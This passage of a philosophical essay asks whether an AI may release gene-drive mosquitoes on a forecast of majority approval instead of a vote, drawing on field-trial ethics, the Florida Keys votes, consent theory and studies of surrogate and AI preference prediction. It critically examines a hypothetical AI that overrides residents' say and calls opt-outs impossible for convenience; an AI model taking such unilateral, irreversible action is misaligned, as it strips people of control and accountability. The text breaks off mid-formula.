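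An obvious remedy is to let any resident stop the release. But if every person has a veto, the decision can go ahead only when everyone approves, which is a rule of unanimity. Suppose that 1,000 people each approve with a probability of 0.99 and that their answers are independent. The probability that all of them approve is 0.99 multiplied by itself 1,000 times:

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004

If 1,000 people each independently approve a proposal with a probability of 99%, the chance that all of them approve is about one in 23,000. For an even chance of unanimity, each would have to approve with a probability of about 99.93%. For an even chance among a million residents, each person's chance of refusing would have to be below one in a million.

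Real people's answers are not independent, because neighbours talk to each other and read the same news. If their answers tend to match, unanimity is more likely than the formula implies. But one person with a firm objection can prevent it, and almost any large group contains such a person.

A veto is also a much greater power than opting out, because a resident who vetoes the release decides not only for herself but for a million people, 700,000 of whom wanted it. Keeping the old mosquitoes is an indivisible decision too, and some people will die of malaria because of it. A minority veto, which requires more than one objector, falls between unanimity and majority rule.

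### What researchers do instead

Medical researchers have faced this problem for decades in cluster randomised trials, which assign whole towns, villages or clinics to a treatment rather than individuals. *Ethical and policy issues in cluster randomized trials* (Taljaard, Weijer and colleagues, 2009) describes two such trials that differed in how much choice they left people. In Nepal, researchers tested vitamin supplements for women by assigning whole villages to different pills. Community leaders gave permission for the random assignment, but each woman still decided whether to consent to taking part.

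The other trial assigned each of 22 American and Canadian cities either to no campaign or to an anti-smoking campaign run through the mass media, health workers and workplaces. Residents could not easily avoid their city's campaign. The researchers set up a board of community representatives, but the people they telephoned for survey data did not know they were in a trial. Taljaard and colleagues asked whether a city government has the authority to agree for its citizens, and whether the lack of an opt-out violates their rights. They raised these as questions for research, and the ethics guidelines of the time hardly addressed them. The risk was also low, as most residents faced nothing worse than unwanted advice.

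Singh (2019), in *Informed consent and community engagement in open field research*, looks for precedents for gene drives and gives a more intrusive example. Researchers in rural Pakistan divided 180 square kilometres into nine sectors of about 2,000 people each. In some sectors they sprayed every home, storeroom and animal shed with one of two preparations of an insecticide, and they left the others unsprayed for comparison. Village elders gave permission. The researchers did not ask residents individually, reasoning that refusal would be futile because the spraying was virtually impossible to avoid.

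"Impossible" may be too strong here. Workers spray one room at a time and could presumably have skipped any home where the family refused, although spraying next door would still have changed the mosquitoes around it. Asking thousands of people would have been slow, and many refusals might have ruined the comparison, but these difficulties don't make opting out impossible. A researcher or an AI that finds opt-outs inconvenient has a motive to say they can't be offered.

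Singh thinks the elders' agreement can be an acceptable substitute for individual consent in such trials. Gopichandran, Luyckx and colleagues (2016) accept in *Developing the ethics of implementation research in health* that individual consent is sometimes not feasible, but they hold that a gatekeeper's consent does not replace the need for it. Both can be right about Pakistan if the elders' permission was a good enough reason to proceed but was not the residents' consent.

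Releases of mosquitoes carrying *Wolbachia* resemble the invented example more closely. *Wolbachia* is a bacterium that makes mosquitoes worse at transmitting dengue and cannot infect people. In Cairns, Australia, a research team spent a year planning how to approach residents and two more years talking to them. Residents wanted assurance that the bacterium would not harm people or the environment, so the team ran experiments to test for such harm. It then asked every household in the release areas for written consent, and 97% agreed. If a household refused, the team kept its releases away from that property and the adjacent ones. It also offered mosquito control to people who were worried.

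This opt-out was unusually generous but still incomplete, because mosquitoes fly between homes. It also had a downside for neighbors, since a refusal changed what happened next door. Singh reports occasional tension between the promise not to force the technology on people and the wishes of those who refused. Unanimity would be unlikely even at the 97% rate of agreement. If 100 households each agreed with that probability, independently of each other, the chance that none refused would be about 5%.

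Other teams in the same research programme asked for less consent. On Tri Nguyen Island in Vietnam, researchers asked one representative of every household, and more than 95% agreed, though this figure may not reflect the views of a daughter or lodger who disagreed. In Yogyakarta, Indonesia, after obtaining community support and official approval, researchers released mosquitoes in public places near homes and asked residents for consent only to use private land.

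In 2014 the WHO set out three levels of permission for trials of genetically modified mosquitoes. Individuals who are subjects of the research give informed consent, the people of the trial site grant or withhold community authorisation as a group, and the government or its regulators give approval. A trial may need all three, and consent at one level does not replace the others.

The WHO concluded that living near a mosquito release does not make someone a research subject. Kolopack, Lavery and colleagues (2017) defend this view in *Informed consent in field trials of gene-drive mosquitoes*, arguing that researchers need informed consent for what they do to a particular person, such as injecting an experimental drug, whereas releasing mosquitoes is not directed at any individual. Most trials would use males, which affect the wild population by mating and do not bite. Asking everyone nearby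 for consent would also create obstacles, perhaps insurmountable ones.

This shows that medical consent is the wrong tool, but does not settle what researchers owe residents. A release is meant to change how often people in the area catch a disease, even if it targets no one by name. The contrast with Pakistan is also awkward, since residents there counted as research subjects because the spraying manipulated their environment. And a gene drive released in males soon passes to females, some of which bite. Kolopack and colleagues themselves say that individual consent has a narrow role and that fair authorisation of the whole trial is a harder and more important question.

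Thizy, Coche and colleagues (2020) explain in *Providing a policy framework for responsible gene drive research* that residents cannot opt in or out of an area-wide release, so the community as a whole has to decide. Nobody has agreed how this community authorisation should work. They found that existing guidance gave no clear framework for how a community should decide, or whose views to seek when gene drive insects spread across distances and generations. Researchers have developed their own procedures, which may be biased towards the projects they want to run. Thizy and colleagues want a government, the African Union or the WHO to set the standard.

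Some practices continue without either exit or authorisation. Since the 1940s, American researchers have dropped silver iodide and similar materials into clouds to make rain or snow, and Singh writes that they have typically neither asked permission from the people underneath nor consulted them. At least 42 countries were modifying the weather in 2013. Cloud seeding is nearly a counterexample to the claim that people accept action on presumed consent only with safeguards. It falls short because it has drawn a good deal of suspicion, Montana regulates it by law, and many of the people under the clouds have probably never heard of it. Singh advises gene-drive researchers not to copy the practice.

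### Who is the community?

In 2016 voters in Florida gave opposite answers to a proposed mosquito release, depending on where officials drew the boundary of the voting area. The British company Oxitec wanted to test modified *Aedes aegypti*, the species that carries dengue and Zika, in the Florida Keys, which had a dengue outbreak in 2009. It planned to release three million males in Key Haven, a community of about 1,000 people on an island a mile east of Key West. Oxitec said that up to 97% of their offspring would die, so repeated releases would shrink the local population. The insects had no gene drive, and their altered gene would tend to disappear once releases stopped.

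The US Food and Drug Administration approved the trial in August 2016. Many residents opposed it, and some put up signs reading "No Consent". Opponents said they did not want to be guinea pigs for insects that could fly into their homes. The O'Neill Institute's *Genetically modified mosquitoes the key to eliminating Zika* explains that the local mosquito control district responded by holding two non-binding votes on election day in November, one in Key Haven and one in Monroe County, which covers the Keys.

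The journalist Terry Roen, in *Key Haven residents vote against mosquito test*, gives the results:

| Voters | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key Haven | 224 (35%) | 419 (65%) | No |
| Monroe County | 23,218 (58%) | 16,912 (42%) | Yes |

Key Haven was too small to change the county's answer. Its 643 voters equaled 1.6% of the number who voted in the county poll. Even if all of them had voted no and their votes had been added to the county's total, approval would have fallen only to about 57%. A perfect forecast of Monroe County's vote would have been a yes, even though Key Haven's majority voted no.

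Each electorate has a claim to decide. Key Haven's residents would have had three million mosquitoes released among their homes. The rest of the county shared the risk of dengue and Zika and stood to gain if the method worked, but most of its voters were approving a trial in somebody else's neighbourhood. The opponents' petition had more than 168,000 signatures, over twice the population of the Keys, so most of the signatories must have lived elsewhere.

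The wording of the question may have affected the vote. ContagionLive's *Election Results Show Split on Using GMO-mosquitoes in Florida* reports that Key Haven voters read that the trial would use modified insects "to suppress an invasive mosquito that carries mosquito-borne diseases". Residents still voted no, even though the question included the trial's purpose and none of the objections.

The votes left the decision to the mosquito control board, which had five elected members. Most of them had promised to respect the will of the voters, according to the Cayman Compass, but the voters disagreed with one another. Three of the five seats were also up for election that day, and WLRN (2016) reported that one incumbent kept her seat while another lost his after 20 years. Kolopack and colleagues write that the conflicting results stalled a decision, and that at a later meeting residents said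 a release without their informed consent would violate human rights. Gov1's *Florida Voters Move GMO Mosquitoes Trial, Zika Solve Forward* reports that the board did approve a contract with Oxitec by three votes to two.

Oxitec never held the trial in Key Haven. In 2021 it released a newer strain on other islands in the Keys, with approval from the federal Environmental Protection Agency and the mosquito board. Key Haven's refusal worked as a collective opt-out, but only because the mosquitoes would stay near where they were released. If they had carried a gene drive able to spread along the islands, the county could not have accepted the release without overriding Key Haven's refusal.

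In 2018 the African Union named gene drives for malaria control a research priority, as Thizy and colleagues record. In Burkina Faso, the smaller community agreed to Target Malaria's August 2025 release of modified mosquitoes, but the larger authority, the national government, suspended the project within days of the release. It also sealed the buildings where the researchers kept modified mosquitoes and announced that it would have the insects destroyed.

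The halt is poor evidence of what the people of Burkina Faso wanted. The government had taken power in a coup in 2022 and held no vote on the mosquitoes. Some critics of gene drives in Africa see them as a new kind of colonial experiment. Many citizens may have shared that concern, while others may have wanted anything that would reduce malaria. An AI asked to forecast "the community's verdict" there would first have to decide whether the community is the village, the country or the continent, and neighbouring countries would also have a stake if the insects could cross the border.

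### Moving away

A person who cannot opt out of a decision where she lives may be able to move. Political philosophers have argued about this option for centuries, because it seemed to explain why people must obey governments they never agreed to. John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that anyone who uses a government's territory tacitly consents to its laws, even by lodging there for a week or travelling on the highway. On this view, people who object to the laws but stay when they could leave have still agreed to them.

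David Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that most people have no such choice. A poor peasant or craftsman who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages is not free to leave his country. Hume compares him to a man who was carried onto a ship while asleep. Staying on board does not show that the man consents to the captain's authority, because his only alternative is to jump into the sea and drown.

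Hume's argument does not depend on leaving being impossible, since the man on the ship can jump overboard. Staying is evidence of consent only if the consequences of leaving would be bearable, which is close to Simmons's condition that objecting must not harm the objector badly. In the mosquito example, a resident who wanted to avoid the new insects would have to leave the region, and perhaps the whole range of the species. A doctor with savings might manage that, but a farmer whose land is her livelihood probably could not. An AI that counted the farmer as an approver because she stayed would repeat the mistake of inferring the man's consent from his staying on the ship.

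Even so, expensive exit can partly substitute for an opt-out. It spares those who can afford to leave. If thousands of families sold their homes before a release, their departure would be evidence that the forecast was wrong, and a government that lost their taxes would have a reason to reconsider. That evidence would be skewed towards people with money, since objectors who couldn't afford to move would stay.

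People cannot avoid a global effect by moving. If an AI altered the whole atmosphere, a person who left the country where it operated would breathe the same air in the next one. If she stayed, nobody could infer her opinion from that, because leaving would not have helped. She might gain some influence over the decision by moving to a country whose government opposed the change and could act against it, but moving would not exempt her from the decision.

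People who cannot leave can still object, strike, or refuse to cooperate with the decision-maker. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes and work has reason to listen. An AI that already controlled what it needed for the act would lose less if they refused, and objections after an irreversible act could change nothing. The English patients succeeded partly because they had seven weeks between the announcement and the first planned upload, and because the people in charge could still call it off.

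## Can a correct prediction replace a decision that people have not made?

Suppose the AI correctly predicts how each of the region's million residents would vote, with exactly 700,000 in favor of the new mosquitoes. Real forecasts contain errors, but setting those aside isolates the moral question. If the AI can already predict the result correctly, holding a vote may seem pointless, especially while people are dying of malaria.

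If the forecast were perfect, refusals could no longer reveal a mistake in it, which removes one reason for letting people refuse. The 300,000 residents who would have voted no would still have to live with the result. Whether the AI could justify this to them, or even to those who would have voted yes, depends on how much a predicted agreement counts when nobody has actually agreed.

### Agreements that nobody made

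In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing the basic principles of their society without knowing their own talents, tastes or ambitions. He argued that the principles they would agree on are just. The best-known reply is *The Original Position* (1973), an essay by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Dworkin wrote that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", and that this agreement could not bind anyone because nobody had made it.

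An actual contract gives people a reason to keep to its terms beyond their reasons for signing. Someone who misjudges her own interests and signs a bad deal has still agreed to it. A hypothetical contract adds no such reason. In one of Dworkin's examples, two poker players discover halfway through a hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to abandon the hand, but the other refuses because he knows he is about to win. His opponent could tell him that he would have agreed to abandon such a hand if someone had raised the question before the game, but this only points out that abandoning the hand is fair. The imaginary agreement gives him no further reason to abandon it, whether or not doing so is fair.

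The date of an agreement matters too. Suppose the owner of a painting would have sold it for $100 on Monday but learns on Tuesday that it is valuable. A court cannot fairly make her sell it for $100 on Wednesday. Similarly, an AI that correctly forecast approval of the mosquitoes in January could not rely on that forecast in June if residents had since learned of a new risk.

Dworkin makes an exception for the unconscious patient. If the patient would have agreed to a transfusion at the time, he lost nothing when the doctor went ahead without asking. The doctor can use this justification even if the patient later converts to a religion that forbids transfusions. The 700,000 residents who would approve of the mosquitoes seem to be in the same position, as long as the AI forecasts the opinion they would hold on the day of the release.

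But the AI, unlike the doctor, could have asked. Enoch mentions the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil's example of an absent colleague who would gladly lend his book to anyone who asked, but would resent someone borrowing it without asking. Some of the 700,000 may feel the same way about the mosquitoes. If 70% would approve of the release but only 40% would approve of skipping the vote, an AI that did whatever most people wanted would have to hold the vote.

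The AI cannot tell the residents who would have refused that they would have agreed. It can only argue that the release is right, perhaps because it will save thousands of lives. That may be a very good argument, but it doesn't depend on the AI's forecast.

### Living by your commitments and having the final say

Enoch thinks hypothetical consent can have some moral significance in its own right. He defends this view against an argument close to Dworkin's. Suppose a transfusion is permissible because the patient would have agreed to it, and she would have agreed because she wants to live. Then her wish to live seems to make the transfusion permissible, and her hypothetical consent adds nothing to the justification.

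Enoch replies that she might have agreed for any of several reasons, such as fear of death, a duty to her family or a desire to finish a philosophy paper. If any of these would be enough, the doctor needs to know only that she would have agreed, not why. Enoch compares this with science, where a biologist may explain what a substance does by its solubility in water, even though different physical structures can make a substance soluble.

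To find out when hypothetical consent matters, Enoch asks why actual consent matters. He answers that actual consent protects autonomy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes as the capacity to live by reasons and motives that are one's own. Enoch divides autonomy into two values, which he calls nonalienation and sovereignty.

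Nonalienation means living in line with one's deep commitments. Enoch compares an unconscious Christian Scientist with an unconscious man who is terrified of needles. Both would refuse a transfusion if they were awake. Enoch thinks the doctor may treat the man but is less sure about the Christian Scientist, and he is confident that treating her would at least be more troubling. A forecast of their answers cannot explain this difference, because both answers would be the same. The refusals differ in how they fit into each person's life. The Christian Scientist identifies with her faith and wants it to guide her, while the man may wish he could get rid of his fear.

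Sovereignty means having the final say over matters that are one's own to decide. Enoch's example is a daughter who refuses to pass her father the salt because she worries about his health. He thanks her for her concern but insists. If she still refuses, she violates his autonomy, even though the salt doesn't bear on anyone's deepest commitments. She cannot defend herself by saying that he would have chosen differently under other conditions, because the choice was his and he has made it.

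Enoch concludes that hypothetical consent can sometimes serve nonalienation but can never serve sovereignty. This helps explain why doctors can treat an unconscious patient based on a forecast of what she would want. She cannot decide anything, so the final say is of little use to her. The main question left is whether the treatment fits her commitments, and a forecast can help answer it. The residents in the mosquito example can decide, so their sovereignty is also at stake.

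Even for nonalienation, the AI would need to forecast people's deep commitments as well as their votes. Enoch describes a devout but weak-willed Christian Scientist who, if conscious and facing death, would accept a transfusion against those commitments. A forecast that he would accept is correct, but Enoch says he doesn't know what the doctor should do if this patient is unconscious. Some of the 700,000 might likewise vote for the mosquitoes out of fear and against their own convictions.

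A perfect forecaster could do better than a ballot, because a ballot gives mild unease the same weight as a conscientious objection. Suppose the AI finds that 250,000 of the objectors feel about gene editing much as the man feels about needles, while the other 50,000 have a religious conviction against altering living creatures. On Enoch's view, the release would do something worse to the 50,000, because it would override their deep commitments as well as deny them a say. The AI could look for another way to fight malaria that these people could accept. But Enoch warns that we may not want the state to diagnose its citizens' deep commitments, and many people would presumably be just as wary of an AI doing so.

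Enoch is much less willing to rely on hypothetical consent in politics than in medicine. He agrees that it would count in favour of a political arrangement if it fitted everyone's deep commitments. But a dictatorship that did this would still be a dictatorship, because the people under it would have no say. He calls theories that base political authority on hypothetical consent "hopeless". The AI has a weaker case than this dictator, because its decision would not fit the commitments of everyone it affects.

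In a later paper, *How nudging upsets autonomy*, Enoch applies the same two values to nudging, which means arranging people's choices so that they tend to choose what is good for them. He argues that a nudge breaks the connection between these values even when it violates neither. People may end up living by their own commitments, but not because they had the final say. An AI that gave people exactly what they would have chosen would also break this connection, and it would take away their final say as well.

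### Justifying a principle to everyone

Political philosophers who appeal to hypothetical consent usually have a whole society in mind, so their arguments might suit the AI better. Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, defends such arguments by limiting what they are supposed to prove. In her view, hypothetical consent can show that a political principle is justified, but not that anyone has to obey it or that the state may force them to.

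A government can be legitimate even if a particular person has no duty to obey it. For example, an American at home in the United States has no duty to obey most Canadian laws, even if Canada's government is legitimate. Stark also imagines a man who weeds her garden without asking and then demands $25 because she would have agreed to pay that much. Even if he is right about that, he cannot make her pay, because she never actually agreed.

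On this account, hypothetical consent justifies a principle by appeal to what idealised people would choose. These people are fully rational and understand human needs, and in some versions they do not know facts that might bias them, such as how rich they are. If they would choose a principle, every actual person has a reason to accept it. Stark stresses that the principle must be justified to everyone. If people have equal moral standing, no group can justify authority over people who have no reason to recognise it.

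A forecast that 70% of residents would approve does not meet this test, because it covers only what actual residents would say, not whether the other 30% have a reason to agree. The AI could instead try to forecast what idealised residents would choose, but that is a different question, and a vote could no longer confirm the answer.

Stark is also concerned with abstract principles, which leave many decisions open. A principle that allows private property, for example, is compatible with many property laws. Idealised residents might all agree that the region should reduce deaths from malaria without taking reckless risks. That principle could support the release, but also spending more on vaccines and bed nets, or waiting for a genetic change that scientists could reverse.

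A defender of the release could still tell an objector that she has good reasons to accept it, whether or not she recognises them. Stark quotes the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argues that we cannot make political institutions voluntary, and that the closest we can come is to show that everyone has sufficient reason to accept them. Stark thinks it is somewhat misleading to call this a kind of voluntary agreement. Surgery against a patient's will is not voluntary, however good her reasons for having it. Under Stark's defence, the AI therefore still needs some other justification for imposing its decision on people who refuse.

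### When a refusal is wrong

In *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, David Estlund (2005) argues that some refusals should be void, just as some consent is. He points out that people usually disregard consent given under threat or without knowledge of crucial facts, but count every refusal, even one made for a terrible reason.

Estlund gives the example of a flight attendant trying to help injured passengers after a crash. She tells Joe, who is uninjured, that she needs him to do as she says. It would be wrong for Joe to refuse. If he refuses anyway, the usual view implies that she has no authority over him, so he escapes a duty by behaving badly. Estlund thinks Joe is under her authority just as if he had agreed. He calls this "normative consent", meaning the consent a person ought to have given.

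Joe also has a duty to obey some of her mistaken orders. If she orders him to fetch bandages when it would be slightly wiser to look for water first, he should still fetch the bandages. Estlund uses this detail to show that she has real authority and that Joe is not simply following good advice.

If the AI could rely on normative consent, it could tell the 300,000 objectors that they ought to have agreed. The forecast would do almost nothing to support that answer, because a refusal is void when it is wrong, and it isn't wrong just because 70% of other people would have said yes. If refusing were wrong, the release could go ahead even if nobody approved, whereas reasonable refusals would stand even if 99% approved. The AI would therefore need good moral judgment, which the ability to predict votes would not give it.

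Many refusals in the mosquito example would be reasonable. A resident could accept all of the AI's evidence about malaria and still think that no one should make an irreversible change to a wild species while other treatments are improving. She does not seem to be doing anything wrong, since, unlike Joe, she is not abandoning injured people in front of her for no good reason. Someone who rejected the release only to annoy a political opponent might be acting wrongly, because malaria kills hundreds of thousands of people a year.

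Estlund uses normative consent to explain how one person can come to have the authority to give orders to another. He does not claim that every wrongful refusal is void. If someone wrongly refuses to be touched, others normally still may not touch them. The AI changes the insects around the residents without ordering the residents to do anything. This seems closer to touching someone than to asking for bandages, so even a wrongful refusal might still be binding.

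Not all philosophers accept that a flight attendant's authority can help to explain a state's. Edmundson (2011) argues in *Consent & Its Cousins* that normative consent has too few of the virtues of real consent to explain why people must obey governments. If he is right, normative consent cannot give an AI political authority either.

### The objection from ordinary laws

A defender of the AI could argue that it seems unfair to require the AI to let people opt out, since a right to opt out was never what made collective decisions legitimate. A citizen who votes against a tax still has to pay it, and she cannot opt out of her country's central bank, army or air pollution rules. Few people think these arrangements are illegitimate just because nobody can leave them.

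A stronger version of the objection compares the forecast with a real vote. Suppose the region votes on releasing the mosquitoes, with 700,000 people in favor and 300,000 against. Most supporters of democracy would accept the result, perhaps with some special protection for the minority. Now suppose the AI correctly forecasts this result and releases the mosquitoes on the same day without holding a vote. The same mosquitoes are released, and the same people get what they want. If the vote could bind the minority, it is hard to see why a perfect forecast of it could not.

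Simmons thinks majorities can bind only people who have personally consented to majority rule, so he would reject the starting point. But by that standard most existing governments lack authority over most of their citizens, so the AI would be no worse than a parliament in this respect.

The objection is right that a collective decision can be legitimate even if nobody can opt out of it, so the lack of an opt-out is not enough to condemn the release. But the AI then has to show that a forecast can do what a democratic decision does, and rules for unconscious patients and organ donors who never stated a preference no longer help it much. If a vote only revealed what people want, a perfect forecast could fully replace it.

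### What a vote does besides counting opinions

A vote also authorises an act, because the voters decide whether it happens. Enoch's father can claim the final say over his salt, but no resident can claim it over the region's mosquitoes. Each resident can claim a share in the decision, though that share is tiny in a vote of a million people. If the AI acts on its forecast instead, nobody has a share, including the 700,000 people who get what they want.

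In *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy*, Lovett and Zuehl imagine that a reliable deity creates an algorithm that takes in a society's current conditions and produces perfectly just laws. Citizens could replace their legislature with it. They accept that a very unjust society would have weighty reasons to do so, but argue that citizens would lose an important democratic value, because they would no longer be the joint authors of their political life.

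They compare this with choosing a partner, a career or a place to live. People want their lives to be of their own making, and a lottery that happened to pick the partner they would have chosen would not give them that. A life can match someone's aims without expressing them. To be the author of their life, a person must at least have caused its important parts.

The AI's forecast comes closer than the deity's algorithm to making citizens the authors of a decision. The algorithm responds to what is just, whatever the citizens think, while a perfect forecast depends on their opinions. If enough residents turned against releasing the mosquitoes, the AI would not release them. The residents' opinions therefore help to cause the result, and a defender of the AI could argue that a vote does no more than this.

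A person can cause a decision without making it. Suppose a man reads his wife's diary, learns that she wants a particular car and buys it with her savings. Her wishes caused the purchase, and he may have judged them perfectly, but she did not buy the car. Lovett and Zuehl say that government policy must express the citizens' joint intentions. A resident who has never thought about gene drives has no intention to release one, even if the AI knows what she would decide after thinking about it for a week.

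Some philosophers think this kind of authorship matters less. According to Lovett and Zuehl, Niko Kolodny and Daniel Viehoff explain the special value of democracy through equality alone. Democracy prevents a hierarchy in which some people rule over others, or it helps citizens relate to one another as equals. Under the deity's algorithm everyone would be equally powerless, so on these views citizens might lose none of that value. But a real AI has owners and engineers, who would have power over everyone else in the region if they could change what it forecasts or which questions it asks.

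A vote also comes after a debate, in which people can change their minds. Suppose that only 45% of residents approve of the mosquitoes today but that 70% would approve after six months of debate. A perfect forecaster might know both numbers. If it relies on the second and releases the mosquitoes today, 550,000 people will live with something they oppose. At least 250,000 of them would have come to support it, but they have not heard the arguments that would have persuaded them. They might become convinced later, but by then they could not act on any remaining doubts.

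Debate can change the proposal too. In Cairns, residents' worries led researchers to run extra safety experiments before releasing any mosquitoes. A perfect forecaster might predict those worries and run the experiments itself. But over time, it might have fewer opinions to predict. People learn about public questions partly because they expect to be asked to decide. If residents knew that nobody would ask them, many would have little reason to form an opinion.

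Finally, a vote makes someone answerable. Politicians who campaign for a release have to defend it in public, and voters can remove them if it goes badly, as voters in the Florida Keys could remove members of their mosquito control board. People who lose a vote can also organise for the next one. An AI that acts on a forecast can only respond to complaints by saying that most people would have agreed. If the release harms the region's wildlife, residents may not know whom to blame, and they have little reason to blame themselves because they never voted on it.

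These benefits do not make the result of a vote right. In *Position*, a 2026 workshop paper, Kazeev and Phan argue that developers should not align AI with aggregated human preferences, because majorities have often supported discrimination and other harmful practices. They distinguish the legitimacy of a process from the quality of the norms it produces, since a majority can vote for something terrible and a wise ruler can impose something good. An AI that acts on a perfect forecast of a vote would repeat the majority's mistakes without the process that makes a majority's decision legitimate.

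Real votes also often fail to give citizens the full value of self-government. Lovett and Zuehl accept that citizens who stay home miss out on this value, and that ignorant or irrational voters get less of it. They also think deep disagreement reduces joint authorship without destroying it. That is little comfort to an outvoted resident, who has to live with a decision she opposed, but she took part in making it and had a chance to persuade the people who outvoted her.

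### Elected politicians guess too

Most laws never go to a popular vote. Elected representatives settle many questions between elections, and they rely on polls, letters and their own experience to guess what voters want. Their guesses can be badly wrong. If they may still impose an indivisible decision based on a poor guess, it seems strange to forbid an AI to impose one based on a perfect prediction.

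A representative's right to decide comes from being elected, not from guessing correctly what the public wants. If members of a parliament misjudge public opinion and pass an unpopular tax, people still have to pay it until parliament repeals it. Representatives can also vote against what they think the public wants, because voters elected them partly to use their judgement. An AI that relies on a predicted verdict has only the prediction to support its claim to decide, so if the prediction turned out to be wrong, the AI would have had no right to act.

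A parliament could give the AI such a right by passing a law requiring it to release the mosquitoes if it forecasts that more than two thirds of residents would approve. Residents who disagreed would be in much the same position as people who opposed any other law that passed. They could lobby against the law before it passed, and vote for a party that promised to repeal it before the release. The AI's authority would come from parliament, and the forecast would only establish whether the law's condition had been met.

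Governments already delegate many decisions to unelected regulators and central bankers, so letting an AI act on a predicted verdict would not be entirely new. Delegation becomes harder to defend as it grows. If a parliament handed over every decision, including whether to take its powers back, its citizens would end up with something like Lovett and Zuehl's algorithm.

Politicians and the AI also differ by degree. Some voters live in districts where the same party always wins, and cannot realistically vote anyone out. In a country whose government took power in a coup, an AI that followed a perfect forecast of public opinion might respond to citizens far better than their rulers do. That would be a reason to prefer the AI to those rulers, but citizens would have no say under either.

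### What a perfect forecast can do

Under each of these views, a perfect forecast of majority approval is not enough to give the AI authority over the residents who would have refused. The forecast can still matter morally, and the views differ on how much.

| View | What a perfect forecast can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Dworkin | Help to justify an act towards someone who would have agreed at the time | Bind people who would have refused, or strengthen the case that the release is right |
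| Enoch | Help the AI to respect people's deep commitments, if it forecasts those as well as their votes | Give people the final say |
| Stark | Help to justify a general principle, if it shows what idealised people would choose | Oblige anyone to obey, or permit the AI to use force |
| Estlund | Identify who would refuse and why, so that others can judge the refusals | Make a reasonable refusal wrong |
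| Lovett and Zuehl | Keep decisions in line with what citizens want | Make citizens the authors of those decisions |

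## How accurately can AI predict what a society would decide?

No real forecaster is perfect. Relatives often have to predict what an unconscious patient would choose, and researchers have measured how often they are right. We can compare an AI's accuracy with theirs, first when it predicts one person's choice and then when it predicts the choices of a million people.

### Predicting one patient's choice

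When a patient cannot decide, most American states tell doctors to turn to a surrogate, usually a close relative, who is supposed to make the choice the patient would have made. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) describes 16 studies of how well surrogates do this. In a typical study, researchers asked patients to imagine that a stroke had left them in a coma and on a breathing machine, and to say whether they would want doctors to revive them if their heart stopped. The surrogates separately predicted the patients' answers. Across 19,526 pairs of answers, the surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patients did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not help.

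Relatives also tend to be overconfident. In *I Wish I Knew*, Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) studied 667 people over 50 in Switzerland whose partners had answered the same survey. More than 80% thought they knew their partner's wishes about medical treatment rather well or very well. But 27.3% were wrong about whether their partner wanted resuscitation after a cardiac arrest, and others said they did not know.

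An accuracy figure means little without a baseline, such as the score a forecaster would get by giving the most common answer every time. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports a test with 200 pairs of patients and surrogates. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke and no treatment, surrogates were right 96% of the time. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so someone who had never met them could have beaten their relatives by always answering yes. Statisticians allow for this with a measure called kappa:

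kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Since nearly everyone said yes, chance alone would produce about 95.1% agreement. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and here it is (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18. For the question of whether the patient would join a certain kind of clinical trial, kappa was −0.02.

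Shalowitz and colleagues tested whether a general rule could predict patients' treatment choices as accurately as the relatives who act as their surrogates. Their rule, drawn from American opinion surveys, predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would refuse it otherwise. It used no information about the patient's own values. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases and surrogates were right in 78.4% of the same cases, which were probably easier than average.

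In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a more refined version, the Patient Preference Predictor. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, researchers would survey many people about their characteristics and treatment preferences, then use the patterns to estimate what a similar patient would choose. Critics objected that this would treat the patient as a member of a group. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend a personalised alternative. They would further train a large language model, which is software trained on vast amounts of text, on material by or about the patient. They have not yet completed and tested a detailed prototype.

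*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes software trained on data from 1,811 Swiss participants. It predicted whether people wanted resuscitation with up to 70.6% accuracy, which was better than their partners did. The data came from the same survey that Meier and colleagues used. In their sample of couples, 63.3% of people wanted resuscitation, so predicting yes for everyone would probably have been right about 63% of the time. The software seems to have improved on that by about seven percentage points.

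Tests of language models give similar figures. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on choices made by a cancer patient. Given 28 choices, the model predicted 20 more with 70.5% accuracy. Given only five, it scored 53%, little better than a coin toss. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, also by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, reports 80.0% accuracy on choices between donor kidneys, using five earlier choices per patient. Both tests used synthetic patients, whose answers a computer had generated from patterns in real patients' choices, so the results may not carry over to real people.

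*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that language models predicted a person's decisions about who should receive a kidney little or no better after seeing 20 of that person's own choices. A small conventional model fitted to the same 20 choices predicted the person's other decisions with about 82% accuracy when each decision had to favour one patient, so the examples contained useful information that the language models did not use. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may do better on all these tasks.

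### How a language model stands in for a public

Researchers simulate a public by repeating this kind of prediction for everyone in a real survey. They give a language model each respondent's profile, such as that of a 58-year-old woman without a degree who calls herself moderate, and ask how that person would vote. They then add up the answers to forecast the whole group's vote. They call these simulated respondents "silicon samples".

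An AI can also learn from a citizen's own answers and then vote for her on new questions. Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, propose this for people who own shares through mutual funds and rarely have a say in how the fund votes. When the fund manager Vanguard let investors choose a voting policy in a pilot programme, only 2% of those eligible took part. In the proposed system, a model estimates the probability that each investor supports a proposal, and the fund adds up the estimates:

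predicted support = v₁π₁ + v₂π₂ + … + vₙπₙ

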